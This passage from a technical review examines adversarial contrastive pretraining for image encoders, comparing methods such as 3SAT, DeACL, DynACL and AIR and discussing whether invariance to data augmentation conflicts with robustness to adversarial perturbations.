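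An average over 16 crops is a steadier target than a single other crop, which may explain part of the improvement. The two methods also use different losses, which could also contribute. Both scores are low for this dataset, where Luo and colleagues measured about 40% for ACL under the same kind of attack. Many crops can make the task easier, but this experiment doesn't show that they remove the need to attack milder images.

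### How good are 3SAT's results?

Fang and colleagues report large gains over DynACL on CIFAR-10 under all three ways of adding a classifier.

| Test | DynACL, robust (%) | 3SAT, robust (%) | DynACL, standard (%) | 3SAT, standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 45.04 | 49.73 | 77.41 | 89.14 |
| Adversarial linear probing | 45.72 | 54.81 | 72.87 | 88.23 |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | 50.54 | 66.79 | 81.84 | 93.55 |

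With linear probing, 3SAT also reached 28.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 48.20% on STL-10. Pretraining took 14.3 hours, compared with 29.4 hours for DynACL on the same graphics card, mainly because 3SAT attacks one version of each photograph instead of two.

3SAT's robustness gain under linear probing is plausible, since DeACL with the ProFeAT team's teacher reached 48.15% robust accuracy on the same network, only 1.6 points below 3SAT. 3SAT's standard accuracy is more unusual, at nine points above DeACL's.

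The full fine-tuning result is much more surprising. Fang and colleagues compare it with 55.54%, the score they report for the best supervised ResNet-18 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. That model dates from 2021, so the 11-point lead may not hold against the best supervised ResNet-18 today.

Even so, 66.79% is far outside the usual range for this network. ACL, DynACL, DeACL and ASTrA all finish between about 49% and 52% after full fine-tuning, despite their different encoders. Rebuffi and colleagues needed a WRN-70-16 and 500,000 extra images to reach 66.56%. 3SAT's standard accuracy of 93.55% is also higher than the 93.02% that Luo and colleagues report for ordinary supervised training, although adversarial training normally lowers standard accuracy by several points.

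The comparison doesn't show that pretraining caused the jump. The ACL and DynACL scores exactly match those in Luo and colleagues' paper, so they appear to be copied rather than measured again with 3SAT's fine-tuning code. At least one copied number is wrong. RoCL's robust accuracy under adversarial linear probing is listed as 8.72%, which is its linear-probing score on CIFAR-100, but Luo and colleagues measured 29.69%.

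Fine-tuning ACL's and DynACL's encoders with 3SAT's own script would show how much the fine-tuning contributes. Rerunning AutoAttack on 3SAT's final network would check for an error in the evaluation. Until then, the linear-probing score is the safer measure of what 3SAT adds.

### How much is due to augmentation?

Each method changes other things besides augmentation. The table lists the main differences from ACL, along with the closest test of augmentation alone.

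| Method | Images attacked in training | Other changes | Effect of augmentation on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | Originals | Pseudo-labels, high-frequency view, three sets of normalisation layers | +6.7 points from attacking originals instead of crops (PGD) |
| DeACL | Mildly augmented | Clean teacher, no negatives for the student, heavier weight decay | +38.4 points from mild instead of contrastive augmentation |
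| ProFeAT | AutoAugmented | As DeACL, plus a projection head and a new attack | +2.5 points from AutoAugment instead of mild augmentation (GAMA) |
| 3SAT | Originals | No negatives, rising adversarial weight, one set of normalisation layers | Training fails with augmented views |

These effects don't measure each method's advantage over ACL. DeACL loses 38 points when its student is given an unsuitable recipe, but its published lead over ACL is about six points. We can't attribute all of that lead to augmentation, because weight decay alone can change DeACL's robustness by more than ten points.

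Normalisation makes 3SAT's results particularly hard to interpret. When Fang and colleagues gave 3SAT separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, as in ACL, it reached 38.42% robust accuracy and 72.37% standard accuracy under linear probing with the adversarial layers. With shared layers, it reached 49.73% and 89.14%. The 11-point difference in robust accuracy is more than twice 3SAT's lead over DynACL.

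In ACL and DAJAT, by contrast, sharing layers greatly reduced robustness. In 3SAT, the adversarial layers process only near-identical pairs, and the method has no negatives to keep different images apart. Sharing layers may help because the strong clean views then train the layers used at test time. Fang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but one way to do so would be to add negatives to 3SAT.

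### Large pretrained encoders

More recent work applies DeACL's division to existing encoders. Many of these studies use CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. Researchers keep a frozen copy of the encoder as the teacher and fine-tune another copy on adversarial examples. This avoids adversarial training during the long, compute-intensive first stage.

*LORE* (2025) does this without labels for CLIP and for DINOv2, a large encoder trained on images alone. It trains the encoder to reduce the damage from attacks while limiting how far clean representations may move from the original encoder's. A single setting controls that limit and therefore the balance between robustness and ordinary performance. In DeACL, $\lambda$ sets the same balance.

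*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes an encoder so that its representation of an attacked image matches the original encoder's representation of the clean one. The fine-tuned encoder can then replace the original in models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, so adversarial training doesn't have to be repeated for each task.

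Robust fine-tuning on ImageNet can improve performance on some tasks with clean images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests whether encoders agree with people about which of two images is more like a third. Fine-tuning with a perturbation budget of 4/255 raised CLIP's accuracy on clean images by 3–7% and also helped DINO and DINOv2. This task differs from classification, where robustness usually lowers clean accuracy.

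These studies show that a clean first stage followed by an adversarial second stage can work on images much larger than CIFAR's. They provide less evidence about augmentation strength, particularly for CLIP, because its captions supply much of the content information that SimCLR has to get from matching altered views.

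## Is invariance to augmentation at odds with robustness to perturbation?

The methods above treat invariance to augmentation and robustness to attack as goals that training must balance. They don't show whether the two conflict in principle or only in networks of a certain size, trained in a certain way. Neither property produces the other, but a classifier can usually have both unless images of different classes are too close together. Several experiments have reduced the conflict just by changing how the network is trained.

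### Average views and worst-case perturbations

For an encoder $f$, the two properties correspond to two quantities:

$$A(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t,t'}\,\|f(t(x)) - f(t'(x))\|, \qquad W(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are random augmentations and $\delta$ is a perturbation within the budget. An encoder is invariant to augmentation if $A$ is small compared with the usual distance between images, and robust to perturbation if $W$ is small by the same comparison.

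An augmentation can change almost every pixel a lot, but it has only about ten parameters, such as crop position and hue shift. A perturbation is tiny, but the attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently. $A$ is also an average, so it can stay small even if a few views match badly, whereas $W$ depends on the worst perturbation of each image, which random augmentation will almost never produce.

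Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, make the same distinction for classifiers. They define the rate of invariance as the share of images that keep their predicted class after a random rotation or shift, and the fooling rate as the share whose predicted class changes under attack. They note that if a classifier is perfectly invariant to a transformation that only rearranges pixels, such as a flip, its maximum fooling rate is the same on transformed images as on the originals. Such invariance therefore makes the transformed images as robust as the originals, but doesn't determine how robust the originals are.

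### A white dot and a black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two classes. One is a white dot on a grey background, and the other is a black dot in the same place. Each image has $d$ pixels, with grey equal to 0, white to 1 and black to −1.

One possible classifier uses only the pixel where the dot sits. To reach the boundary between the classes, an attacker has to change that pixel by 1, the dot's full contrast with the background. But if the dot moves by one pixel, the pixel the classifier uses becomes grey, so the classifier is robust to perturbation but not invariant to shifts.

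Another classifier adds up all the pixels. The total is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one, wherever the dot is, so this classifier is invariant to shifts. But an attacker can bring the total to zero by changing every pixel by $1/d$. In a 32 by 32 image, this change is about an eighth of one of the 255 brightness steps.

Singla and colleagues prove that a shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the average brightness of an image. In this example, that restriction shrinks the Euclidean margin between the two classes from 2 to $2/\sqrt{d}$, so a linear classifier cannot be shift-invariant without losing robustness.

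A nonlinear classifier can be both invariant and robust. Suppose it adds the brightest and darkest pixel values in the image and checks the sign of the sum. The sum is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black dot, wherever the dot is, and its sign stays the same under any attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.5.

Training doesn't necessarily find such a solution. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the fragile brightness rule. The shift-invariant network they trained was about equally fragile, while changing a fully connected network's prediction took a perturbation of length close to 1. On MNIST, making a convolutional network less shift-invariant also made it more robust. Larger networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their architectures also differed in other ways.

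### Clean contrastive encoders are fragile

The ACL encoder did not resist attacks when it used its clean normalisation layers, which suggests that the invariance to augmentation that ordinary contrastive encoders learn is not enough for robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* tests this on ImageNet with seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, none of them adversarially trained.

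Averaged over all the attacks, MoCoV3 lost 46% of its accuracy and the supervised network lost 55%, so label-free training appears safer by this average. The average includes very weak attacks, such as one that changes a single pixel and hardly affects any of the networks, and the results under 20-step PGD are quite different.

| Encoder | No attack (%) | PGD, budget 0.25 (%) | PGD, budget 1 (%) |
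|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.60 | 0.25 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 42.39 | 1.06 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 39.63 | 0.65 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 42.38 | 1.48 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 25.65 | 0.18 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 35.26 | 0.37 |

The budgets are presumably in units of 1/255, since a budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. If so, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget defeats every encoder. At the smaller budget, some label-free encoders do better than the supervised one and some do worse.

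The same work also compares versions of BYOL trained with different augmentations. Under attacks designed for each image, BYOL lost 56% of its accuracy with the full set of augmentations and 60% without colour distortion. Under universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image, the losses were 39% and 46%. BYOL was slightly more robust with more augmentation here, but the effect is tiny compared with that of adversarial training.

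### Do contrastive encoders ignore the features that attackers exploit?

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary classifiers are fragile because images contain non-robust features. These look like noise to people but help predict the label, and a small perturbation can alter them. Contrastive learning doesn't use labels, so the resulting model might rely less on such features and thus be more robust.

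In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the first part of this idea. They built one dataset containing only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier and another containing only robust ones. They trained several kinds of encoder on each and divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved on ordinary images. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.79 with robust features and 0.43 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.07. For supervised learning on Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio with non-robust features was 0.65.

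SimCLR thus uses these features much less than a supervised network does, but that doesn't make it robust. Li and colleagues attacked four kinds of encoder (supervised, contrastive, masked-image and diffusion) with AutoAttack at half the usual budget. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the least robust kind scored 0.00%. Training on robust features alone raised this minimum only to 0.23% with features from a supervised model, and to 1.16% with features from a robust contrastive one. None of the label-free encoders had more than trivial robustness.

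Random flips and small shifts raised the robust accuracy of a supervised network trained on a dataset of robust features from 4.27% to 12.37%. Adding colour jitter raised it to 12.76%. So augmentation can bring out some robustness without adversarial training, but these scores are very low, and an adversarially trained model had already shaped the data.

Another of their experiments suggests a weakness in adversarial contrastive learning itself. They generated attacks with different losses and measured how much each attack lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-10.

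| What the attack tries to raise | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.51 |
| InfoNCE, with augmentation and projection head | 70.31 |
| InfoNCE, without either | 59.76 |
| Distance between the clean and attacked representations | 33.20 |
| Classification loss | 0.78 |

An attack on the full contrastive loss caused a drop of only eight points, so the perturbation that most harms the contrastive task is evidently quite different from the one that most harms a classifier. ACL trains against the contrastive kind, which may matter less at test time. DeACL's attack, which pushes the student's representation away from a fixed target, resembles the much more damaging attack in the fourth row. But Li and colleagues did not test encoders trained with adversarial contrastive learning, so this remains a guess.

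### When robustness goes too far

Robustness is a kind of invariance, since a robust classifier's prediction doesn't change under small perturbations. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows that a classifier can be too invariant. Familiar adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity by changing the classifier's prediction without changing the correct label. The paper studies the opposite failure, in which a perturbation changes the class a person would assign but not the classifier's prediction.

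Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that would make people give image $x$ a different label. A classifier that is robust to perturbations larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must get some changed images wrong, while one that is robust only to smaller perturbations can still be fooled by larger changes that people consider harmless. No single perturbation budget solves both problems, because pixel distance doesn't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that does match is as hard as the classification task itself, because a classifier with such a distance could copy the label of the nearest example.

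They demonstrated the problem on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, or 40% of the brightness range. For each test digit, their algorithm looked for the closest image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and most of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

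One defence they tested provably classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any perturbation of this size. It matched people's labels on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that these perturbations never change a digit's label.

Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test images, because a dataset may contain cues that are more robust than the property people care about. Suppose one number, either 0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label, and another number, either 1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign. A classifier that uses the second number withstands perturbations of up to 0.99, even though a change of just over 0.5 can reverse the true label.

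Augmentation can help by randomising the second number, so that the classifier has to rely on the first. Robust accuracy then falls at large budgets, as it should. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on attacked images that they had also rotated and shifted. This made high robustness at large budgets harder to reach, but the networks agreed with people more often. They still did worse on these examples than an undefended network.

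This conflict probably doesn't explain ACL's weakness on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The usual budget is therefore usually too small to change the class people see in a whole photograph, although strongly augmented crops of different classes can be closer together.

### Rotation and adversarial attacks

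Kamath and colleagues study a more direct conflict between augmentation and robustness. In their theoretical example, one feature stays fixed under rotation but indicates the correct class with probability only $p$. The class also determines a faint pattern across $d$ other values, which rotation shifts cyclically. Each of these values is noisy, but together they identify the class almost perfectly.

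To be more accurate than $p$ on rotated inputs, a classifier has to use the faint pattern. But an attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each value slightly, by at most $4/\sqrt{d}$ according to the supplement to *Can we have it all?* If the classifier's accuracy on rotated inputs is at least $1-\eta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}$$

With $p = 0.8$, 99% accuracy on rotated inputs limits accuracy under attack to about 75%. With $p = 0.99$, the limit is 99%, so there is practically no conflict. The theorem shows that a trade-off is unavoidable on some data, and that its size depends on how reliable the robust feature is.

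They also measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a convolutional network, using labels throughout. The table gives accuracy on plain images, on plain images under PGD attack, and on images randomly rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Plain (%) | Attacked (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89 | 0.05 | 33.99 |
| Ordinary, with rotation | 85.00 | 0.00 | 83.78 |
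| Adversarial | 80.08 | 44.88 | 33.07 |
| Adversarial, with rotation | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |
| Adversarial, then ordinary with rotation | 85.46 | 0.00 | 83.99 |
| Ordinary with rotation, then the curriculum | 66.58 | 37.16 | 63.04 |

Adding rotation to adversarial training raised accuracy on rotated images by 20.6 points but lowered it by 12.1 points under attack and by 25.5 points on plain images. Training for one property and then the other also failed, because the network lost the first property while learning the second.

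The last row uses CuSP, a curriculum that makes both tasks harder whenever the learning rate drops. The rotation range grows from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees, and the attack budget from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. All three scores were 4.4 to 12 points higher than with full-strength rotation and attacks from the start. A good part of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the training procedure. Even so, accuracy under attack was 7.7 points lower than with adversarial training without rotation.

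CuSP strengthens augmentation during training, whereas DynACL weakens it, because the two methods are tested on different kinds of images. Kamath and colleagues want a network that recognises upside-down images, so it must train on them until the end. DynACL's encoder is never tested on enlarged greyscale crops, so it can lose some of its invariance to them without hurting its test results, once that invariance has helped it to group the images.

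Invariance and robustness are harder to combine when the rotations and shifts are also attacks, rather than random. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) finds that alternating between kinds of attack during training is critical for a good balance. In all but one setting, though, its best combined method was less robust than networks specialised for that setting.

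### The case that they support each other

Jiang and colleagues designed ACL on the assumption that training for invariance can also improve robustness. They argue that networks are fragile partly because a small change in the input can cause a large change in the features. Contrastive learning already trains an encoder to keep features consistent across views, so an attacked image can serve as another view.

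ACL's results support training on both augmented and attacked images. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ACL was on average 2.42 points more accurate than an earlier robust pretraining method across 19 kinds of attack that neither had trained against. But because ACL uses both kinds of images, this doesn't show that augmentation helps by itself. In ACL's comparison of pretraining methods, clean SimCLR added far less robustness than ACL did.

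Xu and colleagues try to strengthen the link with adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR). They start from a causal model in which every image has a content, such as a cat, and an independent style, such as its colouring or framing. Only the content determines the label. In this model, an augmentation is an intervention that changes only the style. ACL adds a step, because the attacker makes the image adversarial before it reaches the encoder. Xu and colleagues argue that style shouldn't affect this step either.

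To turn this into a loss, they take an original photograph $x$, an augmented view $x^u$ and the attacked version of that view, $\tilde{x}^u$. For each image in batch $B$, they compute

$$p_u(x) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,\tilde{x}^u)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in B} e^{\mathrm{sim}(x_k,\,\tilde{x}_k^u)/\tau}} \cdot \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(\tilde{x}^u,\,x^u)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in B} e^{\mathrm{sim}(\tilde{x}_k^u,\,x_k^u)/\tau}}$$

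where $\mathrm{sim}$ compares the encoder's outputs for two images. The first fraction measures how close the attacked view is to the original photograph, relative to the other photographs in the batch. The second does the same for the attacked view and its clean version. AIR then compares the values for two augmentations, $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIR}} = \sum_{x \in B} p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)}$$

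The loss is zero when the choice of augmentation doesn't affect these relations. A loss of zero alone wouldn't make the encoder robust, since attacks could move both views equally far. Xu and colleagues therefore add AIR and a version without the attack to the usual contrastive losses, each with a weight of 0.5. The table shows the linear probing results.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | CIFAR-100, robust (%) | STL-10, robust (%) | CIFAR-10, standard (%) | CIFAR-100, standard (%) | STL-10, standard (%) |
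|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.39 | 15.78 | 35.80 | 78.27 | 45.70 | 67.90 |
| ACL-AIR | 38.89 | 16.14 | 36.94 | 80.03 | 49.75 | 68.91 |
| DynACL | 45.05 | 19.31 | 46.49 | 75.39 | 45.67 | 69.59 |
| DynACL-AIR | 45.17 | 20.45 | 47.66 | 78.08 | 46.84 | 72.30 |

AIR improved DynACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.12 points, but its standard accuracy by 2.7 points. The robustness gains on the other two datasets were a little over one point. On CIFAR-100, AIR added more robustness to DynACL than to ACL, which is evidence against the idea that DynACL's weak late augmentation leaves AIR little to correct.

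AIR also helped ACL's features transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, raising standard accuracy from 32.61% to 39.45% and robust accuracy from 9.98% to 11.04%. More invariance thus went with slightly more robustness in these tests, but it mostly improved accuracy on clean images. Xu and colleagues also prove that if a representation is exactly independent of style, predictions in later classification tasks are too, though those predictions can still be wrong under attack.

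### Asymmetric InfoNCE

The contrastive loss itself may cause some of the conflict. An attack pushes an image's representation towards those of other images. Training then pulls the clean image towards its attacked version and away from the negatives, even though the attacked version may lie close to one of them. Yu, Lou and colleagues call this identity confusion in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022).

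One of their remedies treats attacked images as inferior positives. The attacked representation still moves towards the clean one, but the clean one moves less in return. For a clean representation $z_i$ and an attacked one $z_j$, they replace the usual similarity with

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z_i, z_j) = \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, \bar{z}_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sim}(\bar{z}_i, z_j)$$

where a bar means that training treats the representation as fixed. The value of the similarity is the same for every $\alpha$, which only determines how much each side moves. At $\alpha = 0.5$ both move equally, as in ordinary InfoNCE. At $\alpha = 0$ the clean image isn't pulled towards the attacked one at all, much as DeACL's frozen teacher never moves towards the student.

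Yu and colleagues can also raise $\alpha$ towards 0.5 as the distance between original and attacked representations shrinks. Like DynACL, this changes the task during training, but the change depends on the encoder's progress instead of the epoch number.

Their other remedy treats attacked images as hard negatives. It puts more weight on separating an attacked image from images of other photographs that it has come to resemble, and corrects for those that probably belong to the same class. They added both remedies to two existing methods. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with linear probing.

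| Change to the loss | RoCL, standard (%) | RoCL, robust (%) | AdvCL, standard (%) | AdvCL, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 38.98 | 81.35 | 51.00 |
| Inferior positives | 87.63 | 41.46 | 82.37 | 52.33 |
| Hard negatives | 84.14 | 40.00 | 81.34 | 52.61 |
| Both | 85.69 | 42.96 | 83.15 | 52.65 |

These robust accuracies were probably measured with a weaker attack than AutoAttack. AdvCL scored much lower under AutoAttack in Fan and colleagues' own tests. In the table, inferior positives improved clean and robust accuracy for both methods without extra computation. If robustness required worse clean representations, changing only how strongly the two images attract each other should not have improved both accuracies.

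### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Invariance and robustness conflict by definition when an attacker can make images of different classes identical, as can happen with close crops. This conflict rules out robustness only on those crops, and a network can be robust on whole photographs without being robust on them. 3SAT never attacks augmented images, so it doesn't require robustness on those crops. A perturbation budget large enough to change the true label creates a similar conflict, though 8/255 on CIFAR-10 seems well below that level.

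The trade-off that Kamath and colleagues prove comes from the data and disappears as the robust feature becomes more reliable. In the dot example, the data allow both invariance and robustness, but the two conflict because linear classifiers and some trained networks use only the average brightness.

The causes of the rotation results on CIFAR-10 are harder to separate. Rotation lowered accuracy under attack by 12.1 points, and the curriculum recovered 4.4 of them, so the training procedure accounts for at least that much of the loss. Limited capacity is a plausible reason for some of the rest, since accuracy on plain images also fell sharply, and Li and Spratling found that larger networks tolerate harder augmentation. Training larger networks with and without rotation, under the same curriculum, would show how much the remaining gap shrinks as network size increases.
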